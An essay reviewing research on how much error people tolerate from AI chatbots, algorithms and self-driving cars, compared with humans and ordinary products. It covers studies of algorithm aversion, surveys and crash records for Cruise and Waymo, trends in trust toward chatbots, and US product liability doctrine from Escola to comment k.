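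This matters for AI products because their users mostly make repeated choices about whether to use them. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ignore it, ask again, and decide whether to use the chatbot for the next question. The insulin patients also show that people do not always turn against an algorithm when its mistakes could injure them. But these patients had presumably already accepted the algorithm, so the data may leave out people who distrust such systems.

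Recent studies agree that aversion to algorithms depends on the situation. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 280 people, confirmed an earlier finding that people are more willing to use a model's predictions if they can adjust them. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference. Chatbot users can rewrite or discard any output, so the finding about adjustment implies that they should be relatively forgiving. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with 905 participants that the preference for humans over AI shrank when both were improving, even in a creative field such as tattoo design.

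Other results are less favourable to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked people to identify military targets, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Members of the public rejected the algorithm's correct advice 45.1% of the time. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who receive some training in AI, did so 44.4% of the time. Some of these rejections may reflect reluctance to change a first answer, whoever contradicts it, rather than distrust of algorithms. Rejecting correct advice can still have severe consequences. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

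No single one of these experiments deserves too much weight. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins complains that many studies in the field are too small and that fewer than a tenth of the papers he has read make their data public. Small studies with flexible analysis can easily produce opposite findings, so some of the conflict between these results may be noise.

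### When a company's chatbot fails

Marketing researchers study how customers feel about a company after something has gone wrong, which is closer to the question a business faces. Their findings also differ.

Texas McCombs' *Sorry, Siri* describes ten studies by Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi, with 2,999 participants in total. In one, people read about an investment firm's costly mistake, made by either an algorithm or a person. In *Consumers’ Tolerance When Confronted with Different Service Types in Service Retailing* (2024), Yu, Cai and colleagues asked 119 students to imagine that a new camera was faulty and that an online agent, either human or chatbot, could not replace it in time. In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues showed 286 business students a chat in which an agent failed to book them a restaurant table.

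| Study | What participants rated | AI at fault | Human at fault | More lenient towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas McCombs | Attitude to the company, 0 to 7 | 4.55 | 3.63 | AI |
| Yu and colleagues | Tolerance of the failure, 1 to 5 | 2.90 | 2.36 | AI |
| Kuanr and colleagues | Wish to avoid the brand, 1 to 7 | 5.95 (plain chatbot), 5.62 (humanlike chatbot) | 5.31 | Human |

The restaurant result depends on how much the booking mattered. For an ordinary dinner, participants' wish to avoid the brand did not differ significantly between human and chatbot failures, averaging 5.86 after a plain chatbot failed and 5.54 after a human did. For a wedding anniversary, the averages were 6.02 and 5.04. Kuanr and colleagues take this as evidence that people react more strongly to chatbot failures when the service is important, but most of the extra gap came from greater forgiveness of the human.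 It is hard to see why people would forgive an employee more for spoiling a more important evening, and with fewer than 50 participants per group on average, the drop may be due to chance.

The study of the faulty camera also has problems. Yu and colleagues suggest that people excuse chatbots because they think them less competent than human staff. Participants did rate the chatbot as less competent, but by the study's own estimate this made them less tolerant of its errors, so something else must have made them more lenient. The questionnaire may partly explain the leniency, because two of its four questions about tolerance mentioned "an intelligent customer service agent", a phrase that suits a chatbot better than a human employee.

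Another possibility is that people excuse the chatbot and blame the company instead. Yu and colleagues argue that customers see a chatbot as having little control over what it does, so they hold the firm that runs it responsible. Kuanr and colleagues cite earlier research in which customers blamed the company more than the chatbot. In the investment study, however, participants held the brand less responsible when an algorithm had caused the harm. Some of the Swedish patients also held people responsible. One said that technology could not take the blame and that the radiologist was always accountable. A lack of anger at the machine therefore does not show that people tolerate the product, because a customer can forgive a chatbot and still leave the company that runs it.

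Giving a machine humanlike features has had opposite effects in different studies. When the faulty investment program was named Charles, people's attitude to the firm was 0.51 points lower than when the program had no name. Participants who read about Charles also gave less to a hunger charity afterwards, an average of $1.60 instead of $2.05. According to Texas McCombs, people see more of a mind in an algorithm with a name and so blame it more. In the restaurant study, however, the chatbot with a name and a humanlike picture did its brand less harm than the plain one. The settings may explain the difference. The restaurant's customers were talking to the chatbot, and a friendly manner can soften a refusal. Charles never spoke to anyone, so the name may only have given readers somebody to be angry with.

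The general chatbots combine both features, since they have names and converse. They also apologise readily when users point out a mistake. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies for three kinds of error. People generally preferred an apology that explained what had gone wrong. But when the chatbot had invented a reference to an article, which participants saw as a serious error, no type of apology was clearly more popular. Every apology came with a successful correction, so the study does not show how many mistakes an apology can make up for.

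### Why the results conflict

MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an attempt to reconcile research on whether people prefer AI or humans by combining 163 earlier studies. The analysis tested whether people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which reports that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, cites older findings that fit this explanation. In those studies, people relied on friends more than on recommendation software when choosing books, films and jokes, and people imagining they were patients followed a doctor's advice about an operation more often than a computer's. But a preference for human advice doesn't show that people accept fewer errors from AI.

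According to expectation-disconfirmation theory, a standard account of customer satisfaction, people judge a product by how well it performs relative to what they expected, so the same result can disappoint one buyer and please another. The Swedish patients expected medical technology to be almost perfect, so any error would have disappointed them. A chatbot user who expects the occasional invented fact has less reason to be disappointed by one. The German survey offers some support, because people who expected more errors also accepted more (the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.43). But these correlations might only reflect a tendency among some respondents to give high numbers from one question to the next.

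The theory works only if we know what people compare the AI with. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), a study from MIT, varied the size of the mistakes that an AI and a human forecaster made. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its errors became smaller or the human's became larger. Participants turned against the AI when its error was larger than they would have expected from a human, not merely when it did worse than they had expected of the AI. If this also holds for chatbots, people will tolerate many mistakes in tasks where a human would also struggle, but they will be much less tolerant in tasks they think a human would do better, even if they already expect chatbots to make mistakes.

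It also suggests why people might not hold chatbots to the standard they apply to kettles. No person does a kettle's job, so people compare a kettle with other kettles, nearly all of which work. A chatbot does things that used to require a person, such as drafting a letter or explaining a tax rule, and people know that a friend or colleague would sometimes get these wrong. The Swedish patients could also compare the AI with a person, but they thought of it as medical equipment and wanted it to be perfect. People could thus hold the same system to a strict or a lenient standard, depending on whether they see it as a device or as a substitute for a person.

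The stakes of an error explain another part of the conflict. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants pictures of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it detected. She told them the system could only detect people, not judge danger. Even so, their ratings depended more on where people stood relative to the tracks than on any other factor, including how easy it was to see the people the AI had missed. They were judging the harm an error might do, although she had asked them how well the AI did its job.

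People who judge errors by what is at stake will seem intolerant in a study of cancer screening and relaxed in a study of diagrams, even if they treat humans and machines alike. Most of the strict answers come from medicine, criminal justice and credit, while complaints about chatbots are mostly about quality failures. But the stakes don't explain every result. The macular patients were making choices about their sight and hardly cared whether a human read their scans, and the investment firm's customers forgave an algorithm more readily for a costly mistake.

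Results also depend on whether researchers ask people for a limit or watch what they do. The Germans who said they would accept errors in 5% to 7% of cases gave up nothing by being strict. They might have answered differently if asked how much longer they would wait for a loan decision in exchange for fewer errors. Chatbot users do face such a choice, because the alternative may be an hour of reading or no answer at all. Few people would call a tool acceptable if told in advance that it would fail half the time, but participants in the diagram experiment who had just watched one fail in five attempts out of ten still offered an average of 21 cents for a chance at 50 cents.

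Everyday use of AI may also overstate how much error people accept, because they can miss wrong answers. In the diagram experiment, participants saw every failure and a summary of the results, so it measured how they responded to errors they knew about.

None of these studies directly tests whether people are more patient with AI than with ordinary goods. They mostly compare AI with humans, and the closest evidence on other machines is the Swedish patients' belief that technology should always work. A better test would repeat the diagram experiment with three groups who see the same record of successes and failures, attributed to an AI tool for one group, a human illustrator for another and an ordinary drawing program for the third. If participants bid more for the AI tool than for the drawing program after the same five failures, that would be evidence that people tolerate errors more from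 AI than from ordinary software.

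## Does being new earn a technology more patience?

People may forgive AI tools for some mistakes because the tools are new. Enthusiasts do seem to be more patient with new products, which they choose knowing that they have faults. But the wider public is often stricter with a new machine than with an old one, at least when the machine can kill. Self-driving cars are a good test, because they are about as new to most people as chatbots and much more dangerous when they fail.

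### Why novelty might help

A new product's first users are unusual because they have sought it out and expect faults. Companies encourage this attitude by labelling products as unfinished. Google labelled Gmail a "beta", or test version, for more than five years after launching it in 2004. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview".

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found a small group of such enthusiasts. They asked 896 Americans how safe a driver would have to be, compared with other drivers, before they would take a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human taxi driver. Nineteen people would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked at the bottom for safety, but only one would ride with such a human. Careless answers can't easily explain the gap, because they should have been about as common in both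 groups. The 19 were only about 4% of their group, but a company can launch a product with a much smaller share of the public as customers, so enthusiasts may at first be the only people whose patience anyone can observe.

People also expect new technology to improve quickly. That alone is a poor reason to put up with its errors today, since a customer could ignore the product and come back when it works. It is a better reason if she needs practice before she can benefit from the improved version. Suppose an AI assistant now costs a worker $5 a week more in mistakes than it saves her. She expects that in a year a new version will be worth $20 a week to her, but only after three months' practice. She should wait nine months and then start practising, which would cost her about $65.

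Finally, buyers have no settled standard for a new kind of product. In late 2022, nobody knew how often a chatbot ought to be right. Self-driving cars never had this advantage, because everyone could compare them with human drivers.

### Voluntary, dreaded and unfamiliar risks

Research on how people perceive risk gives reasons to expect less patience with new technologies. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use the risks people already took to infer which risks they accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Like other inferences from behaviour, the figure is doubtful where people didn't know the risks they were taking.

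*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes a 1978 study in which Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants rated the risks or benefits of each, said how much safer it would need to be to be acceptable, and scored it on nine characteristics. Two broad dimensions summed up most of these scores. "Dread" risks provoke a gut fear and are likely to kill, perhaps many people at once. "Unknown" risks are new, involuntary or delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed fully understand them. The riskier an activity seemed, the more participants wanted its risk reduced.

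The evidence that people are less tolerant of dreaded risks is stronger than the evidence that they are less tolerant of unfamiliar ones, although this research is often taken to show both. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. They found the same two dimensions, with dread having more influence than in 1978. The link between how risky an activity seemed and how much safer people wanted it to be had become too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, for example, but considered that risk roughly acceptable.

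The published averages also allow a rough test of novelty. The seven risks that participants rated newest, including nuclear power, vaccinations and food colouring, had an average perceived risk of 27. The seven oldest, including swimming and hunting, averaged 33. Participants wanted the new group to be about 1.7 times safer and the old group about 1.6 times safer, almost no difference. But none of the 30 risks was really new in 2013. Even nuclear power, the newest, scored 3.7 on a scale from 1 (new) to 7 (old), so the test may miss how people judge a technology in its first few years.

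On these scales, a chatbot's ordinary errors should be fairly easy to tolerate. People usually consult a chatbot by choice, they can ignore or check its answers, and its mistakes rarely kill anyone. Google's AI Overviews are less voluntary, but users can scroll past them. Many people fear what AI might do in future, but few dread being given the wrong opening date for a museum. Chatbots are also new, and users can't tell in advance which answers will be wrong, which should make errors harder to tolerate. If this is right, people put up with chatbots because little is at stake and they feel in control, and novelty may even count against the product.

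### How safe people want self-driving cars to be

Self-driving cars are new too, but they have few of the other advantages. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator writes that "a language model may give you nonsense, a self-driving car can kill you." Passengers also can't steer, though they choose to ride, and pedestrians don't choose to take the risk.

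Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China how acceptable they found a series of death tolls, such as one person a year in every 10,000. One group judged tolls from human-driven cars and the other judged tolls from self-driving cars. More people accepted lower tolls, and the researchers used this relationship to work out what toll a given share of each group would accept. For the same share of people to accept them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars.

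In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar ratio for deaths, 5.5. Participants in both countries also wanted crashes that only damaged property to be 3.5 times rarer with self-driving cars than with human drivers, so the fear of being killed can't fully explain why they were stricter with self-driving cars.

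The ratios are more informative than the limits themselves. Half of the Chinese participants said they would accept a yearly risk of death from human driving of about two in a million. The World Health Organization's estimate of the real risk was about 90 times higher, and people in China travelled by road anyway. If both groups understated the risk they would accept in practice to a similar degree, the ratio between their limits is still useful for comparison.

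In a follow-up experiment, 292 Chinese students imagined riding either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car. Both groups were told that their ride had the average safety of all human drivers, but those who imagined the self-driving car were less willing to accept the risk and felt more fear. According to Liu, Wang and Vincent's analysis, lower trust, not fear, accounted for the difference in risk acceptance. This suggests one reason people are strict with new machines. The machines have short track records, so someone who hears that one is as safe as the average driver may reasonably doubt it.

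Shariff and colleagues studied another possible reason, which is that most people think they drive better than average. In a survey of 1,745 Americans, the median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as she did. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly also required a safer car.

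In a further experiment with 1,925 people, the researchers told half of the participants that people tend to overrate their own driving. This lowered participants' average rating of their own safety from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and made them less demanding of human drivers, but it hardly changed their demands on self-driving cars. Across the whole experiment, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

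British answers are less strict. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people. The survey used the UK's legal benchmark for self-driving cars, which is a "competent and careful" human driver.

| Safety of the self-driving car | Share willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
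| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The jump from 4% to 37% looks like a demand for parity with a benchmark that is higher than it sounds. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops in and around Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. Participants who were shown examples of crashes often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them, so a car that matched their idea of such a driver would hardly ever crash.

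People also underestimate how often human drivers fail. Road crashes killed or seriously injured 29,711 people in Britain in 2023, but Suraci's respondents guessed 11,402 on average. Someone who made that average guess and wanted self-driving cars to halve the toll would unknowingly be asking for an 81% cut in the real one. This may explain some of the apparent strictness towards self-driving cars.

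### What happened on the roads

In 2023, Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, Google's sister company, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. According to an essay in IEEE Spectrum, Cruise cars drove through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines. In one incident, 20 of them lost their connection to the company's operations centre and blocked traffic. Many of these were quality failures, but according to the essay, there were so many that they turned opinion against the cars in a city that had welcomed them.

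In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, the company soon halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. It isn't clear that the crash alone would have led to this, because Cruise also lost the trust of state officials, who accused it of not showing them the part of the video that showed the dragging.

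Shariff and colleagues suggest one reason a single crash can matter so much. They cite research in which people awarded more damages to victims of a fire caused by a smoke alarm than to those of a fire caused by a refrigerator, because the alarm was supposed to protect them. If people judge self-driving cars the same way, companies that promote the cars as a way to save lives may be making each crash harder to forgive.

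Waymo kept operating, and its record is now long enough to judge. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a four-city study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. The study counted only crashes serious enough that people would typically report them to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymo cars and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

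Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it did slightly worse, but the sample was small. The study doesn't show whether Cruise was much worse than Waymo. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the researchers identified 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise cars but had no mileage for the company.

Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, through the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The next table compares this record with the level of safety that participants in the Chinese and South Korean surveys wanted, with both given as multiples of human drivers' safety.

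| Type of crash | Wanted in China | Wanted in South Korea | Waymo's record in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to property only | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 (all crashes people would report to the police) |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 | Too few miles to say |

The rows don't match exactly, and American drivers are a different benchmark from Chinese or Korean drivers. Still, Waymo roughly meets the safety demand on property damage and exceeds it on injuries. Deaths are harder to compare because human driving over the same distance would lead to only about three deaths, at the American average of about one per 100 million miles.

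Bystanders and passengers did not react as if they were applying these standards to actual failure rates, which should have made most objections fade. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that incidents in which Waymo cars hit animals, including a small dog, led to local protests. A San Francisco supervisor called for letting residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety officials, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

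Passengers took 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, a state record (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). When a fleet is growing, the total number of crashes is a misleading guide to safety. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*).

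Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk explains part of this contrast, since passengers choose the car and bystanders don't. But bystanders don't choose to be exposed to human drivers either. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles* quotes San Franciscans who felt safer cycling or walking near driverless cars, and one who thought it made "no sense" to hold the cars to much higher standards than humans. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Someone who has nearly been run over by a human driver may dread driverless cars less than human-driven ones.

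### Familiarity has not had one effect

Repeated surveys can show whether people become more or less patient as a technology ages. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports annual surveys that used the same questions with about 2,000 Americans each year. Drivers became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated taxis and had less trust in full automation to prevent crashes. But they became more comfortable with fully automated trains and had more trust in systems that steer and control speed while a human driver stays in charge.

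Both kinds of car automation became more familiar over those six years, but trust in them moved in opposite directions. Many people have used driver assistance in their own cars, while most know driverless taxis mainly from the news. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses or driving through police scenes may have hurt the technology's reputation. Consistent with that explanation, polls cited by Shariff and colleagues show that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after widely reported deaths involving Uber and Tesla cars.

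The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also compared the earlier and later answers of 316 drivers. From its figures, about 35% had come to prefer less automation and 23% had come to prefer more, so changes in who answered the survey can't fully explain the shift. These drivers may not have been representative of the country, though. By contrast, S&P Global Mobility (2025) found trust in self-driving cars rising gradually among nearly 8,000 people in eight countries, but they were planning to buy a new car, which may make them keener on automation than the average driver.

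Growing trust in driver assistance did not protect Tesla in court. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver looked for his dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

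Tesla had labelled Autopilot's steering feature "beta". That label may make owners more patient, but the jury did not excuse the company for a death. The victims were standing by the road and had never agreed to test the feature. Still, the verdict is weak evidence about public tolerance, because the jurors examined one crash and did not have to decide how many would be acceptable.

### Have people lost patience with chatbots?

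If novelty explains people's patience with chatbots, that patience should be wearing off. CX Dive reports two company surveys from June 2026 that found frustration with customer-service bots, but neither shows a change over time. In one, three in five consumers would repeat themselves only once before giving up on automated support. In the other, more than a third felt frustrated as soon as they found that AI was handling their request. People also complained about automated phone lines long before chatbots.

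Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and was still 50% in 2025. Americans therefore became warier when chatbots were newest, and their concern did not grow over the next two years as they got used to them. We would expect the opposite if people were more patient with new technology. However, the question covers all worries about AI, including jobs, so the results are weak evidence of how people feel about wrong answers.

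Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The share who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the share who used or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84%. Any developer can take part, so some of the change may come from different people answering.

Even a real rise in distrust would not show that people had become less patient with each error, because they may be using the product more and seeing more errors. In Oumi's tests, the share of Google's AI Overviews that were wrong fell from about 15% to 9%. A user who met errors at those rates, but went from reading two Overviews a day to reading ten, would see 0.9 wrong answers a day instead of 0.3. She could complain three times as often with the same patience as before.

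People also try harder tasks as they grow used to a tool, so the failure rate they experience can rise even as the model improves. And they learn to notice mistakes they would once have missed. A developer who distrusts AI code but keeps using it may have learned how often it is wrong and started checking it. In that case, her trust has fallen to a more accurate level, but the failure rate she will tolerate may not have changed.

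## How much failure does the law allow in an ordinary product?

The law sets no general maximum failure rate for ordinary products. How much failure it allows depends mainly on the harm done. If a kettle scalds its owner, she can claim compensation under product liability law, which covers safety failures. If it only stops boiling water, she must use sales and warranty law, which covers quality failures and usually gets her a working kettle or her money back.

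American courts keep tort law, which covers civil wrongs, separate from contract law. O'Neill and Damsky (2025) explain in *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* that people can typically sue a manufacturer in tort only over injuries to people or damage to property. For pure economic loss, where someone has only lost money, they normally need a claim in contract. Most wrong AI answers probably cause only economic loss, if they cause any harm. A search summary that gets a museum's opening date wrong injures nobody, and an invented legal citation wastes a lawyer's time and perhaps loses them a client. So even if courts treated every chatbot as a product, which is still in dispute, product liability would cover few of its errors.

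For the errors it does cover, American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn.

### One bad bottle

In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the California Supreme Court upheld a jury's award to Gladys Escola, a waitress who was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand, severing nerves and muscles. The court inferred that the bottler had been negligent. Nobody had mishandled the bottle after delivery, so it must have left the bottler with too much gas or a flaw in the glass. The bottler controlled the gas, and an engineer testified that the bottle manufacturer tested about one bottle in 600 at nine times the normal pressure and that these tests were almost infallible. The court concluded that a careful bottler would have caught either fault.

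That inference looks strained, because testing one bottle in 600 can expose a bad mould but will usually miss a single cracked bottle. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to hold manufacturers liable without requiring negligence. He argued that an injured customer can't know what happened inside the factory, whereas the manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. California adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963.

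Under strict liability, a very low failure rate does not excuse the maker. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave the example of "the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes without explanation". That bottle has a manufacturing defect because it differs from what the maker intended and from the other bottles.

The maker may still sell bottles that fail at this rate, but it has to pay for the injuries. An essay named after the case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, puts Escola's award at $2,900. If one bottle in 10,000 injured someone that badly, compensation would average 29 cents a bottle, when a Coke sold for five cents.

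The injured person must prove that the product was defective when it left the maker, which becomes harder as the product ages. In *Jauregui v. PACCAR, Inc* (2026), an Arizona case decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a man died when he drove into a truck that had stalled on a highway. His widow argued that the truck must have been defective because it stalled. It had covered about 121,000 miles without stalling before, and the judges refused to presume a defect. They contrasted the truck with a boat that broke apart after about ten hours of use.

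Someone injured by a chatbot's wrong answer would usually have to argue that the chatbot's design is defective. Wrong answers rarely resemble a manufacturing defect, such as a flaw in a single bottle, because everyone who uses a given version gets the same model, and it produces wrong answers while working as its developers built it.

### Faults that every unit shares

A design defect is present in every unit, so comparing units won't reveal it. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when his load of lumber seemed to tip. He jumped off, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that seat belts would have slowed his escape and that the arms would have turned the loader into a crane.

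The California Supreme Court set out two tests for defective design and allowed an injured person to win on either. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors can consider how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

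O'Neill and Damsky describe another version of the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. Under either version, the failure rate is only one consideration. A brake that fails once in a million miles may be defective if a ten-cent washer would have prevented the failure. A much less reliable device may pass the test if nobody knows how to build a better one.

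Jauregui's widow argued that the collision-warning system in her husband's truck was defective because of the error limits its designers had set. She said the system neither alerted him nor braked. The designers had aimed for no more than one false alert per 1,000 miles and one needless braking per 5,000 miles. At those limits, a truck driven 40,000 miles a year would give 40 false alerts and brake needlessly eight times. She presumably objected to the limits because a system that rarely gives false alarms will miss more real hazards. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because she had not explained why the limits were unreasonable, shown that they departed from industry or regulatory norms, or identified a reasonable alternative. The decision is not a precedent, and the judges did not find that the error rates were acceptable.

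Someone suing over an injury from a chatbot's advice would also have to offer a comparison. A rival chatbot's lower error rate on the same questions would be useful evidence, and the June 2026 test of voting questions found wide gaps between models.

Evidence of a safer alternative design might count for less in Arizona. *Maywald v. Toyota*, decided by the Arizona Supreme Court in 2026, concerned a Toyota driver who fell asleep, crossed the centre line and hit the Maywalds' vehicle. The Maywalds argued that the Toyota was defective because it had no lane-departure warning system. The court disagreed because driving while asleep is not normal use and the vehicle was safe for an attentive driver. It also ruled that juries should weigh the risks and benefits of the product as sold rather than compare it with an alternative design, although the availability of safer products remains on Arizona's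 list of relevant factors.

### Products too new for settled expectations

Courts do not let jurors apply the consumer expectations test to every product, so users' expectations may not determine how safe an AI product has to be. Terri Soule's ankles broke when another car hit her Camaro and a front wheel collapsed into the floor beneath her feet. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), General Motors asked the California Supreme Court to abolish the test, arguing that ordinary consumers know little about how safe a complex product can be. The judges kept it, but only for cases in which users know from everyday experience what minimum level of safety to expect. Drivers know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but not how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision at a disputed speed, so the jury should have used only the risk-benefit test. Soule kept her $1.65 million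 because the mistake had probably not affected the verdict.

The choice of test matters because a maker cannot defend against a consumer expectations claim with expert evidence that the design was a sensible compromise. Under the California jury instructions in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the judge must first decide whether the consumer expectations test can apply. If it can't, the maker can argue about the design's costs and benefits.

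An unexpected injury is not enough to prove a product defective under California's consumer expectations test. Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in her four-day-old Tesla Model X, which had no start button. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into drive and pinned her against a wall. She sued Tesla, relying only on that test, and the trial judge dismissed her claim while allowing that she "may be right" that the car was defective. The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). The judges doubted that consumers share any assumptions about how a car should protect against toddlers, let alone a car as unusual as this one. They reasoned that if her not expecting the injury were enough, every product that hurt someone would be defective.

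A product can become familiar enough for the consumer expectations test to apply. The California Court of Appeal noted that an earlier court had applied the test to airbags in 1995 because they were commonplace, though another court later refused to apply it in a case about a low-speed collision. Drugs have been on sale for far longer, but courts still don't apply the test to rare side effects, because consumers know little about how drugs work. Courts could decide either way on chatbots. Millions of people use them every day, but few know how a model produces an answer or how often it should be right about the dose of a medicine.

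Courts therefore give a new product some leeway, but its maker must still be able to justify the design. In Barker's case, the California judges refused to let the public's low opinion of a dangerous product reduce the maker's responsibility. They cited a lawn mower with an unguarded hole, which could be defective even though anyone could see the hole. By the same reasoning, a chatbot maker could not escape liability for an injury just because everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. Arizona might be more lenient, since its Supreme Court defines a defect as something the ordinary consumer does not reasonably contemplate.

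Even a well-made and well-designed product can be defective if the maker fails to warn of its dangers. One Californian case concerned a telescope with inadequate instructions for attaching its sun filter. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Carlin v. Superior Court* that makers are strictly liable for not warning of risks that they knew about or could reasonably have known about from the available science. A warning lets the user avoid the product or use it more carefully. A maker whose own tests show that its product sometimes gives dangerous advice would therefore find it hard to defend not warning users.

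### Products that nobody can make safe

The ordinary goods most like AI are drugs and vaccines that injure a known share of patients even when the maker does everything right. American law makes an exception for them in comment k to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of case law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow. The comment, reproduced in LSU Law's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* (2002), covers products that cannot be made safe for their ordinary use with present knowledge. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which often had serious side effects but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal.

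Some invented figures show why a rabies vaccine is worth selling even if it injures some patients. Suppose one bitten patient in ten would die without the vaccine, and the vaccine prevents all these deaths but seriously injures one patient in 200. For every 1,000 bitten patients, it would save 100 lives and cause five serious injuries. A cola that injured one customer in 200 would be indefensible, because customers could drink something else.

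The exception applies only if the seller prepares the product properly and gives a proper warning, and the risk is, in the words quoted by the legal blogger Bexis (2011), "a known but apparently reasonable risk". It does not cover a contaminated batch of vaccine. The exception removes only strict liability, so a patient can still sue for negligence.

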